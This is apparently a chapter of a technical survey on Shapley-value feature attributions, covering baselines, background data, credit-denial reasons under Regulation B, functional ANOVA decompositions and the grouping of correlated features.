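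In the minimum example, Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity. At $(0.5, 1)$ it attributes the whole output of 0.5 to $x_1$. If $x_1$ rises to 5, the output doubles, but the attribution of $x_1$ falls to 0. Baseline Shapley instead raises it from 0.25 to 0.5. An applicant would find it hard to accept an explanation in which the attribution of her income fell because she earned more. For images, Sundararajan and Najmi see an advantage in the straight path that Integrated Gradients follows. With a black baseline, this path passes through darker versions of the image, whereas Baseline Shapley mixes black pixels with the original ones.

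The theorem takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't determine which one to use. Sarpong and Commey list common choices, including all zeros, the average of the data and rows from the training set, as well as special ones such as a blurred image. Zeros are rarely a neutral baseline, though they look like one. An applicant with no income and no debts is unusual, for example, and the training data for a lender's model may not include one.

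### Background data as a collection of baselines

The interventional version averages over the background rows separately for each coalition. The Shapley formula only adds, subtracts and weights these averages, so we can treat each row as a baseline and take the average at the end instead. Merrick and Taly state this as

$$\phi_i(v_{\text{int}}) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[\phi_i(v_{x,R})\bigr],$$

where $v_{x,R}$ is the game with the row $R$ as its baseline.

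The hiring rule makes this easy to check. With a woman who lifts poorly as the baseline, gender and lifting get 0.5 each. With a man who lifts poorly, gender gets 0 and lifting gets 1, and with a man who lifts well, both get 0. Weighting these by 10%, 40% and 50% gives 0.05 for gender and 0.45 for lifting, as in the table.

The Dummy property holds when any single row is the baseline, so it also holds for the average over any background the analyst chooses. Conditional Shapley values lack this property, so in general they can't be an average of single-baseline Shapley values.

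An average can also hide attributions of opposite sign. Merrick and Taly explained a model's forecast of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, but in over 60% of the comparisons with single background rows it had the largest attribution of any feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

In another example, a model gave a well-educated person a surprisingly low probability of earning more than \$50,000 a year. Merrick and Taly compared this person with many others and grouped the comparisons that had similar attributions.

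| Reference people | Share | Average prediction | Education | Marital status | Capital gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Group 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Group 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Group 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.70 |
| Group 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| Group 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.14 | 0.01 |

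Education seems irrelevant when the person is compared with the whole data set. Compared with the small fifth group, it is the main reason for the low prediction, and compared with the fourth group, it raises the prediction. More than half of the reference people have similarly low predictions and contribute almost nothing to the explanation. The grouping is useful for exploring a prediction, but it is based on the attributions, so someone still has to decide which group makes a sensible comparison.

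Merrick and Taly also tried a background in which all values of a feature were equally likely. Capital gain then received −0.79, almost the entire difference. The person had no capital gain, like over 90% of the people in the data. But a uniform draw almost never gives exactly zero, so this background compared the person with an unrealistic population in which almost everyone had a capital gain.

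### Whole rows or shuffled columns

An analyst can draw the absent features from the background as whole rows or draw each column separately. In the earlier example, $f = x_1x_2$ with only the cases $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the attributions at $(1,1)$ sum to 0.5 with whole rows (0.25 for each feature) and to 0.75 with separate draws (0.375 each). The difference comes entirely from the empty coalition, whose value is lower with separate draws because they create cases that never occur. The same happens with the hiring rule, where separate draws create women who lift well.

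Using whole background rows and shuffling each column separately give the same attributions for any model that adds up one term per feature, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are correlated. The results can differ only if the model contains interactions between features that are absent together. Marginal and conditional attributions are the same when features are independent, so shuffling columns gives exact conditional attributions for a fictional population whose features are independent. Whole rows are the better default, because the reference prediction is then an average over real cases.

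### The comparison group can change the main reason

Suppose a lender's score is $2 \times \text{income} + \text{savings}$, with income and savings in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 4 scores 10 and is refused. All applicants average 5 for income and 5 for savings, while those who just reached the cutoff of 16 average 4 and 8. Because the model is linear, each feature's interventional attribution is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average of the group used as background.

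| Compared with | Average score | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (5, 5) | 15 | −4 | −1 |
| Just-approved applicants (4, 8) | 16 | −2 | −4 |

Both rows are correct, but they compare her with different groups. Income is the main reason she scored below the average applicant, and savings are the main reason she scored below people who barely got a loan.

Merrick and Taly therefore want analysts to choose the comparison deliberately. They cite psychological research in which people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If software gives an essay a B+, the student will probably want to know how it differs from essays that got an A−, and an average over all essays would help little. Merrick and Taly first formulate such a question, then approximate the attributions against the relevant references, and only then summarize them.

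They tried this on a LendingClub model that gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, too high for a loan. With all applicants as the background, whose average score was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts received 0.10, and credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00. With only accepted applicants as the background, whose average was 0.05, recently opened accounts received 0.11, credit score and income 0.02 each, and debt-to-income ratio 0.03. Recently opened accounts remained the main reason for the high score, but the other three features now accounted for about a third of the difference between the borrower's score and the average.

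### Reasons for a credit denial under Regulation B

American credit law deals with the same choice of baseline. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, implemented by Regulation B, entitles people who are refused credit to the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes how a lender with a scoring system may select those reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score. It can also use the average of all applicants, or any other method that gives substantially similar results.

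For a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, these methods rank the factors by their interventional Shapley values, which are the applicant's points for each factor minus the group's average. The methods differ only in which group they use as the background. The CFPB accepts either group, so in our example one lender could rank income first and another savings. With only two factors, both would probably appear in the notice anyway. But the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help, so when a model has dozens of factors, the choice of group can determine which ones appear in the notice.

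The reasons must also relate only to factors the system actually scored, which rules out the credit that conditional Shapley values can give to factors the model never uses.

Many models don't assign separate points to each factor, though. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo point out that the selection is not straightforward even for a linear model with interactions. They propose Baseline Shapley for such cases, since it only requires running the model on different inputs. Checking whether the results are "substantially similar" to those of the approved methods is harder, because those methods assume that each factor has its own score.

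*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses a weighted average of Baseline Shapley values over real applicants in a band of passing scores. It considers two policies for choosing these references and notes that neither follows from the Shapley rule. The band has a fixed width in calibrated log odds, so recalibrating the model (adjusting its probabilities to match observed default rates) can change who is in it. This could change the reasons given to a refused applicant even though her application is the same.

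The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the core changes concern discrimination claims based on unequal effects, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programs. The commentary still names both comparison groups. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on giving reasons for decisions by complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but this did not remove the commentary.

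### Baselines that hold some traits fixed

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest another use for the baseline. An applicant can't become younger, so an explanation meant to help her could use a baseline with her own age. Replacing her age with the baseline's then changes nothing in any coalition, so age gets a Shapley value of zero.

Suppose the lender's score also contains 0.1 points per year of age. The applicant is 30, and the average applicant is 50. Against the average, her attributions are −4 for income, −1 for savings and −2 for age, a total of −7. If the baseline's age is 30 instead, her age attribution is 0 and the total is −5. That baseline may suit a conversation about what she could change, but it would be a poor basis for a denial notice. Under the CFPB's commentary, a notice can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the denial, and age lowered her score more than savings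 did.

With background data, the analyst can do this by writing her age into every row, which may produce 30-year-olds with 35 years of work experience, or by keeping only the rows of people of about her age, which leaves fewer rows and changes the averages of the other features too. If 30-year-olds average 3.5 in income and 3 in savings, her attributions become −1 for income and +1 for savings, so her savings now count in her favor.

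### How many background rows

After choosing the group, the analyst usually takes a sample from it. The resulting error is easy to estimate, because an interventional attribution is a mean of single-baseline attributions. Merrick and Taly use the usual 95% interval for a mean,

$$\bar\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt N},$$

where $N$ is the number of background rows and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the feature's attributions against single rows. If the software also samples orders, the same formula covers both errors, provided that it draws new orders for each row.

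In the bicycle example, 100 random rows gave the hour of the day an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1, so the smaller sample had suggested the wrong sign. The only warning was that its interval included both negative and positive values. Cutting an interval's width to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rows.

A precise algorithm does not remove the error from using a finite sample of the population as background data. In *QuadraSHAP*, Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) compute Shapley values to any accuracy the user requests for certain models, including one with 396,065 features. They point out that their guarantee applies to the game with the given background rows and does not cover this sampling error.

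According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), the choice of background rows is one of three sources of variation in SHAP explanations, along with the sampling of coalitions and the training of the model. Runs with different background sets can give different explanations for the same prediction of the same model. Some users replace the rows with a few weighted cluster centers to save time. This loses no accuracy for a linear model, because the centers preserve the averages. Other models may behave differently on a center than on the real rows it replaces, and the interval above no longer measures the error.

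*RelShap* (2026) describes the choice between the training data and the full data set as having negligible impact when their distributions match. This is compatible with the variation between runs if the samples are large, because both then estimate the same average. The claim doesn't apply to the loan example, where approved applicants differ from applicants in general by design. The bicycle example also shows that 100 rows can be too few even when they come from the right population.

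*RelShap* cites work by Laberge and colleagues in 2022, who found that a manipulated or heavily skewed background can distort SHAP explanations substantially. In the loan example, a lender could hide the role of income by picking background rows with an average income of 3, the same as the applicant's. Income would then get a Shapley value of exactly zero. No one could detect this from the model or the formula, since both would be correct. It would be harder to do if the lender had to fix the rule for choosing the background before seeing the applicant.

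## Finding out why two versions disagree: functional ANOVA

Even with the same background data, the two versions can give very different explanations of the same prediction. To find out why, it helps to split the model into a constant, an effect for each feature, and interaction effects that depend on several features at once. Statisticians call this split a functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance.

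### How the value function fixes the split

With two features, the split is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = f_\emptyset + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1, x_2).$$

Many splits satisfy this equation. We can treat the model $x_1x_2$ as a pure interaction, or we can call $x_1^2$ the effect of feature 1 and leave $x_1x_2 - x_1^2$ as the interaction. A value function settles the matter if we require $v(S)$ to equal the constant plus all effects that involve only features in $S$. Then

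$$f_\emptyset = v(\emptyset), \qquad f_1 = v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset), \qquad f_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset),$$

and for any set of features

$$f_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

Game theorists call these numbers Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove that the formula gives a valid split of the model whenever the value function meets two conditions. It must return the prediction when all features are known, and $v(S)$ may depend only on the values of the features in $S$. The interventional and conditional versions both meet these conditions. Conversely, every split of the model belongs to exactly one such value function. Choosing between the two versions therefore means choosing between two ways of splitting the same model.

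### Equal shares of every interaction

The split also leads to a simpler formula for the Shapley value. Suppose the features become known one at a time. The effect $f_T$ enters the total at the moment when the last feature in $T$ becomes known, so all of it counts toward that feature's marginal contribution. In a random order each feature in $T$ is equally likely to be the last of them, which gives it $1/|T|$ of the effect on average:

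$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{f_T(x)}{|T|}.$$

With three features, for example,

$$\phi_1 = f_1 + \tfrac12(f_{12} + f_{13}) + \tfrac13 f_{123}.$$

Each feature gets its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Game theorists already knew this rule, and several groups rediscovered it for model explanations around 2022.

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) illustrates the rule with the model $-2x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 0.5x_3$, where the features are independent standard normal. The attributions at $(1,1,1)$ are −2, 1.5 and 0.5. Adding the term $-2x_2x_3$ changes them to −2, 0.5 and −0.5, because the new interaction is split equally between features 2 and 3. Feature 3 now has a negative attribution although its own effect is still positive. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that one cannot tell from the Shapley values alone whether a model contains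 single-feature effects or complicated interactions.

Such sign changes also happen in real models. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) explains how a language model rated the sentiment of "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative effect of its own, yet its Shapley value was positive because of its interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable".

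### A product of two correlated features

For the model $f = x_1x_2$ with standard normal features and correlation $\rho = 0.5$, the prediction at the explained input $(2,1)$ is 2. The average prediction is 0.5, because positively correlated features tend to have the same sign. The Shapley values of the two features therefore sum to 1.5.

| Known features | Interventional $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
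|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 2 | 2 |

In the interventional version, the unknown feature averages zero whatever the known one is, so the average product is 0. In the conditional version, $x_1 = 2$ implies an expected $x_2$ of 1 and an expected output of 2, while $x_2 = 1$ implies an expected $x_1$ of 0.5 and an expected output of 0.5. The interventional attributions come to 0.75 and 0.75, and the conditional ones to 1.5 and 0. The effects behind them are:

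| Effect | Interventional | at $(2,1)$ | Conditional | at $(2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | $\rho$ | 0.5 | $\rho$ | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ alone | $-\rho$ | −0.5 | $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$ | 1.5 |
| $x_2$ alone | $-\rho$ | −0.5 | $\rho(x_2^2 - 1)$ | 0 |
| interaction | $x_1x_2 + \rho$ | 2.5 | $x_1x_2 + \rho - \rho(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ | 0 |

These are special cases of formulas that Fumagalli and colleagues derive for two normal features and a model with linear terms and a product.

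The interventional effect of $x_1$ alone is −0.5 for every value of $x_1$, because setting one input by hand breaks the correlation that had raised the average output to 0.5. The interaction has to offset this loss for both features, so at 2.5 it is larger than the prediction, and each feature gets half of it. In the conditional version, the average output given $x_1 = 2$ already equals the prediction, and the effects of $x_2$ and the interaction are zero.

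Moving from the interventional to the conditional version adds $\rho x_1^2$ to the effect of $x_1$ and $\rho x_2^2$ to the effect of $x_2$, and subtracts both from the interaction. Because the two features split the interaction equally, each one's attribution rises by its own added term and falls by half of the total subtracted. The first feature's attribution therefore changes by $\frac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2 - x_2^2)$, and the second's changes by the opposite amount. At $(2,1)$ with $\rho = 0.5$, the first feature gains 2 and loses 1.25, and the second gains 0.5 and loses 1.25.

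The gap is zero when the two values have the same size. At $(1,1)$, for example, both versions give each feature 0.25, but the effects are −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5 in the interventional version and 0, 0 and 0.5 in the conditional one. Two versions can therefore give an input the same attributions while decomposing the model differently.

### Additive models and their plots

Correlation also changes the split of a model with no interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg show this with $f = x_1 + x_2$ and standard normal features. The interventional effects are simply $x_1$ and $x_2$. The conditional ones are

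$$f_1 = (1+\rho)x_1, \qquad f_2 = (1+\rho)x_2, \qquad f_{12} = -\rho(x_1 + x_2).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and the input $(2,1)$, the conditional effects are 3 for the first feature, 1.5 for the second and −1.5 for their interaction. Each single-feature effect includes what that feature implies about the other, so their sum counts some of the output twice, and the negative interaction corrects this. The attributions are 2.25 and 0.75, compared with 2 and 1 in the interventional version.

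Conditional interactions therefore don't reliably show whether the model combines features. The interaction here is −1.5 although the model only adds features, and it was 0 in the product example, where the model only multiplies them. Interventional interactions are better for this purpose because they are zero for every additive model.

Additive models are popular partly because people can read them from plots. Each feature has a curve, and the prediction is a constant plus the heights of the curves at the person's values. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the interventional attributions reproduce these curves, up to a constant shift, however strongly the features depend on one another. To check this, they trained an additive model on census data about commuting and ran Kernel SHAP with its default settings. The attributions lay almost exactly on the model's curve. They extend the result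 to models with interactions among at most $n$ features, provided that the explanation lists interactions up to that order instead of dividing them among the features.

For the conditional version, the same result requires independent features. In the example with $\rho = 0.5$, the attribution of $x_1$ is $1.25x_1 - 0.25x_2$. Because this depends on $x_2$, the points scatter around a line even though $x_1$ has the same effect in the model for everyone. Scatter in a plot of interventional attributions must come from interactions in the model or noisy estimates, whereas scatter in a plot of conditional attributions may come from correlation alone.

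Bordt and von Luxburg regard their result as a purely statistical reason to use the interventional version, one that needs no causal argument. It is a good reason for anyone who wants to recover the model's formula, but a weaker one when two features are nearly copies of each other. For the earlier model $x_1 + 1000(x_1 - x_2)$, the interventional attributions match the model's curves, but those curves show little about how the model treats real cases.

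### What each method keeps of the split

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, derive the interventional split from a different condition. They require that averaging the model over any set of features, using those features' own joint distribution, has the same result as deleting every effect that involves them. They prove that exactly one split satisfies this condition, and that applying the equal-shares rule to its effects gives the interventional Shapley values. The older partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction as one feature is set to each of its values in turn, equals the constant plus that feature's own effect in this split.

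Their example has the model $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, standardized features and a correlation of 0.3. At the input $(1, -0.7)$, the interventional attribution of $x_1$ is zero, the sum of the feature's own effect, 0.4, and its half of the interaction, −0.4. Hiabu and colleagues conclude that a local explanation that doesn't list all interactions can't be meaningful when features are correlated. This conclusion is too strong for an additive model, where the interventional attributions are the heights of the model's own curves. But the example does show that an attribution can be zero because two effects cancel out.

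The condition also suggests a way to remove a protected feature from a trained model. In their simulation, men work 40 hours a week on average and women 30. Pay is one unit per hour, plus 20 units for being male. The model's median prediction was 29.79 units higher for men than for women. Retraining without the sex column did not change this difference, because working hours served as a proxy for sex. Deleting every effect that involved sex reduced it to 10.57, roughly the part due to hours. This approach treats the difference in hours as a legitimate reason for unequal pay and assumes that sex influences hours rather than the reverse.

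Fumagalli and colleagues use the split to sort a wider range of methods by two choices. One is the value function, for which they consider the baseline, interventional and conditional versions. The other is how much of the interactions to count. A method can count only the feature's own effect, which they call pure, an equal share of its interactions (partial), or all of each interaction it takes part in (full). Some methods for explaining a single prediction fit into the table as follows:

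| Absent features | Own effect only | Equal share | All interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | Baseline Shapley | Occlusion |
| Own joint distribution | Partial dependence plot | Interventional Shapley | |
| Given the known features | M plot | Conditional Shapley | PredDiff |

Occlusion replaces one feature of the input being explained with its baseline value and measures the change in the output. PredDiff does the same, but draws replacement values from the feature's distribution given the other features. The M plot shows the average prediction among cases with the same value of a feature. M stands for "marginal", although the plot uses the conditional distribution.

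As in the earlier sections, the first two rows are the same for a linear model with average values as the baseline, and the last two are the same when the features are independent.

Comparing the columns helps to tell correlation from interaction. Fumagalli and colleagues tested this with four normal features, the input $(1,1,1,1)$ and the model

$$f = 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3,$$

which ignores $x_4$. We can calculate the effects exactly for a correlation of 0.9 between every pair.

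| Feature | Interventional, own effect | Interventional, all interactions | Conditional, own effect | Conditional, all interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 4 | 6.5 | 0.14 |
| $x_4$ (unused) | 0 | 0 | 6.4 | 0 |

In the interventional version, the effect of $x_1$ rises from 2 to 4 when we count its interactions, because the model multiplies it by other features. In the conditional version, any one feature is enough to guess most of the prediction but adds almost nothing once the other three are known, which is a sign that the features are redundant. A linear model with these terms, fitted to simulated data, showed the same pattern.

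### Splits designed for dependent features

When features are independent, all the effects average zero and are uncorrelated with one another. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) stresses that this follows from independence and generally fails for correlated features. Some statisticians reserve the name functional ANOVA for splits that keep at least part of this property. Hiabu and colleagues, for example, write that a functional ANOVA condition leads to the conditional Shapley values, citing Herren and Hahn. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Herren and colleagues say that the equal-shares rule always holds for the Harsanyi dividends, but that the dividends can be read as functional ANOVA effects in the strict sense only if the features are independent. They acknowledge in a footnote that earlier versions did not make this clear.

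Giles Hooker proposed a strict version of functional ANOVA for dependent features in 2007. Every single-feature effect and every interaction must average zero, and each interaction must also be uncorrelated with any function of a smaller subset of its features. With two features, the model's average output plus the single-feature effects is then the best additive forecast of the model's output on real cases, and the interaction is the remainder.

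For the product example, the conditions lead to

$$f_1 = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}(x_1^2 - 1),$$

and the same formula for $x_2$. At $(2,1)$ with $\rho = 0.5$, the effects are 1.2 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 0.3 for the interaction. Equal shares give attributions of 1.35 and 0.15, which match neither the interventional nor the conditional ones.

This third version leaves an additive model's curves unchanged. It gives zero to a feature the model never uses, because only one split can meet all the conditions and a split without that feature does. The split also depends only on the model's outputs for cases that occur. An earlier section showed that no method can have all these advantages when one feature is an exact copy of another. Hooker's version avoids the contradiction because its uniqueness theorem excludes exact copies. As a correlation approaches 1, though, many different splits fit the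 data almost equally well, so estimates become unstable.

Its value function is also harder to interpret. In the example, $v(\{1\})$ is 1.7, which is neither the best forecast of the output given $x_1 = 2$ (2) nor the average output after setting $x_1$ to 2 (0).

Until recently there was no explicit formula for the functions that make up these effects when continuous features are dependent. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) constructs such functions by dividing standard polynomials by the density of the features involved. The analyst then only has to estimate a coefficient for each function, by regressing the model's outputs on the functions. The theorem requires every combination of values within a bounded range to have at least some minimum density, which excludes normally distributed features and features that are copies of others.

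In their experiments, single-feature effects and pairwise interactions often accounted for most of the variation in the model's output, and the single-feature effects closely resembled SHAP explanations. They present their estimator as a proof of concept and do not analyze how fast its error shrinks with more data. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) solves the same problem exactly for categorical features and calculates Shapley values from the effects.

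### A procedure for diagnosing a gap

The two versions agree whenever the features are independent, so any gap between them involves correlation or some other dependence. The analyst needs to find out whether that dependence acts on single-feature effects, interactions or both.

1. **Compute both versions** for the same input, the same list of features and the same data. Estimate the sampling error, and stop if the gap is no larger than the error. Since conditional attributions also depend on the method that estimates the distribution, it is worth repeating them with a second method.

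2. **Inspect the pairwise interactions** in the interventional version. Each needs four values of $v$, and the pairs share most of them. With 20 features, all single-feature effects and pairwise interactions together need only 211 averages over the background data, while a full split needs more than a million. If we subtract the constant, the single-feature effects and the pairwise interactions from the prediction, the remainder is the sum of all higher interactions.

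3. **Split the model into two parts.** Let $g$ be the sum of the interventional single-feature effects, and let $h$ be the rest of the model. Explain each part with both versions. Both versions are linear in the model, so the gap for $f$ is exactly the gap for $g$ plus the gap for $h$.

The example from Hiabu and colleagues shows how the last step works. If its features are normally distributed, the attributions of $x_1$ at $(1, -0.7)$ are:

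| Part of the model | Interventional | Conditional | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1.255 | 0.255 |
| $2x_1x_2$ | −1 | −0.847 | 0.153 |
| whole model | 0 | 0.408 | 0.408 |

The parts $g$ and $h$ also contain constants, which do not affect the attributions. About five eighths of the gap comes from correlation acting on the single-feature effects, and the rest comes from correlation acting on the interaction. In the model $x_1x_2$, the single-feature effects are constants, so the whole gap comes from the interaction. A linear model has no interaction, so the whole gap comes from the single-feature effects.

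Checking a single input in the second step can mislead. The interventional interaction in the product example is $x_1x_2 + \rho$, which is zero whenever $x_1x_2 = -\rho$, so a sample of inputs is better. Too little background data can also produce interactions that aren't there. Bordt and von Luxburg found spurious interactions among four and five features when they averaged over 500 rows to explain a nearest-neighbor classifier. With 5,000 rows most of these disappeared, and using all 133,549 rows changed the results very little. In another test, they could measure an interaction among three features precisely, but they could only detect one among seven features, not measure it with useful precision.

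With many features, the analyst may not be able to compute all the effects. Herren and colleagues suggest adding effects one at a time, starting with single features, until they explain a chosen share of the model's variance. If a small set of effects doesn't explain that share, the analyst should be wary of Shapley values estimated from few coalitions. In an example with six features, they also show that sampling the 12 coalitions with exactly one feature known or exactly one unknown is enough to get exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features.

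If most of the gap comes from $g$, the two versions differ in whether a feature gets credit for what it implies about other features, and the analyst can choose the version that suits the purpose of the explanation. If much of the gap comes from $h$, switching versions will not solve the problem, because both divide the interaction equally among its features. Reporting the interaction separately gives the reader more information than any division of it.

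A large interaction may also exist only on splices. To check, the analyst can fit an additive model to the original model's outputs on real rows. If the fit is nearly perfect, the interaction isn't needed to describe those outputs, and the gap in $h$ comes from outputs that training did not control.

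## Explaining groups of dependent features together

The two versions often disagree about how to divide credit among features that carry the same information. An analyst who doesn't need that division can explain those features as one group. An unused feature can take credit from the feature it resembles and, less obviously, lower the total credit the two receive. Grouping also corrects this lower total.

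### How a copy dilutes credit

For the model $f = x_1x_2$ with independent features that average zero, both value functions give each feature 1/2 at the input $(1,1)$. A second example adds $x_3$, an exact copy of $x_1$ that the model ignores.

| Known features | Interventional $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none, or any one feature | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
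| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

The interventional attributions are still 1/2 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$, with 0 for the copy. In the conditional version, $x_2$ raises the value from 0 to 1 whenever it doesn't come first, which happens in two thirds of the orders, so it gets 2/3. $x_1$ gets credit only in the order $x_2, x_1, x_3$, and the copy only in the order $x_2, x_3, x_1$, so each gets 1/6.

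The total for $x_1$ and its copy has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, although the copy adds no information. In a linear model whose other features are independent of $x_1$, the copy would take half of $x_1$'s credit and leave the total unchanged. In the product model, nine unused copies would reduce the total for $x_1$ and its copies to 1/11, and $x_2$ would get 10/11. A copy of B raised A's credit in Kumar and colleagues' example for the same reason.

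*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) calculates the effect for imperfect copies. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, its formula gives the pair a total of $1/2 - \rho/6$ when all three values are 1, so the dilution grows linearly with the correlation.

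The interaction effects from the previous section explain how the credit is split. In the conditional version, $x_2$ has an interaction of 1 with $x_1$ and another of 1 with $x_3$. Together these count the same output twice, so the interaction of all three features is −1. The pair $x_1$ and $x_3$ gets half of each two-way interaction, 1 in total, but also two thirds of the −1, because it has two of the three features.

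### One player for each group

The remedy is to treat $x_1$ and $x_3$ as a single player, so that they become known together. Neither the pair nor $x_2$ alone changes the expected output, but knowing all three features raises it from 0 to 1, so the pair and $x_2$ each get 1/2 in both versions.

This works for any model if the groups are independent of one another. Let $T$ contain all the features of some of the groups, and $\bar T$ all the features of the others. Then

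$$v_{\text{cond}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T, X_{\bar T}) \mid X_T = x_T\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})\bigr] = v_{\text{int}}(T).$$

The first step fills in the known values. The second drops the condition, because the groups in $T$ are independent of the others. A game between groups uses only coalitions made of whole groups, so the two versions have the same value for every coalition and therefore the same Shapley values. Features within a group may depend on one another in any way, but the groups must be jointly independent, not just pairwise independent.

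If the groups are independent of each other, grouping solves several earlier problems. Splicing whole groups from different rows produces combinations that can occur in the data. Overwriting columns gives the exact conditional value without estimating a conditional distribution. A group that the model never uses gets zero under both the marginal and conditional value functions.

Grouping also makes the calculation much smaller. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), who propose the game between groups in *groupShapley*, give the example of 50 features in five groups, where an exact calculation needs 32 values of $v$ instead of about $10^{15}$. Since the groups are ordinary players, the classical properties hold for them, and their credits add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

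Real groups are rarely fully independent, and any dependence that remains between them makes the interventional and conditional versions differ. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. Grouping $x_1$ with its copy then gives the two-feature product from the previous section, where the attributions at $(2,1)$ were 0.75 and 0.75 in the interventional version but 1.5 and 0 in the conditional one. Putting all three features into one group would remove the disagreement, but the explanation would then be a single number, the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

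### Adding up credits afterwards

Aas and colleagues had earlier grouped features in another way, by calculating a conditional credit for every feature and adding up the credits within each group. They point out that several correlated features may each rank outside the ten most important, although their combined credit would put the group in the top ten.

They form the groups by clustering the features, using the training data. For each pair of features they calculate Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how consistently two features rise and fall together, and take $1 - |\tau|$ as the distance between them. The algorithm starts with every feature in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their least related members. A penalty function determines when to stop merging. They use the same groups for everyone, because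 explanations of different people would otherwise be hard to compare.

One analysis predicted mortgage default from 28 features, which fell into 12 groups by dependence. One customer's explanation still reversed between Kernel SHAP and the conditional estimate, so the grouping did not make the two versions agree. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the two versions give each group the same summed credit when the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. A tree model like the one for mortgages need not have that form.

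In general, adding up the credits and letting the groups play give different answers even with the same value function. If $f_T$ is the effect that involves exactly the features in $T$, the two credits of a group $G$ are

$$\text{added up:}\ \sum_{T} \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}\,f_T(x), \qquad \text{group as a player:}\ \sum_{T\,\text{touching}\,G} \frac{f_T(x)}{\text{number of groups } T \text{ touches}}.$$

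Adding up the credits of a group's features divides an interaction by the number of features, whereas a game between groups divides it by the number of groups. In the example with the copy, the conditional credits of $x_1$ and $x_3$ add up to 1/3, so adding them up does not undo the dilution.

Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree under the same two conditions, independent groups and a model that is additive across them. To see what happens otherwise, they simulated ten normally distributed features, split them into three or five groups, and measured the average absolute difference between the two methods' group credits for 100 cases, using conditional values throughout.

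For linear models, the difference grew with the correlation and was larger with three groups than with five. Products of features from different groups were not enough to increase it. As the formulas above show, both methods divide each product in half because it joins one feature from each of two groups. In another experiment, with the correlation within groups fixed at 0.87, the difference stayed small when the correlation between groups was low. With five groups, only a strong correlation between groups increased it.

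Jullum and colleagues report a large difference between the two methods for a non-linear model with two-feature interactions across groups, even when the features are independent. This is hard to explain, because by the formulas both methods should again divide every interaction in half and agree exactly. The difference may come from sampling error or from extra terms in the fitted model, but it is not evidence that the definitions differ for such a model.

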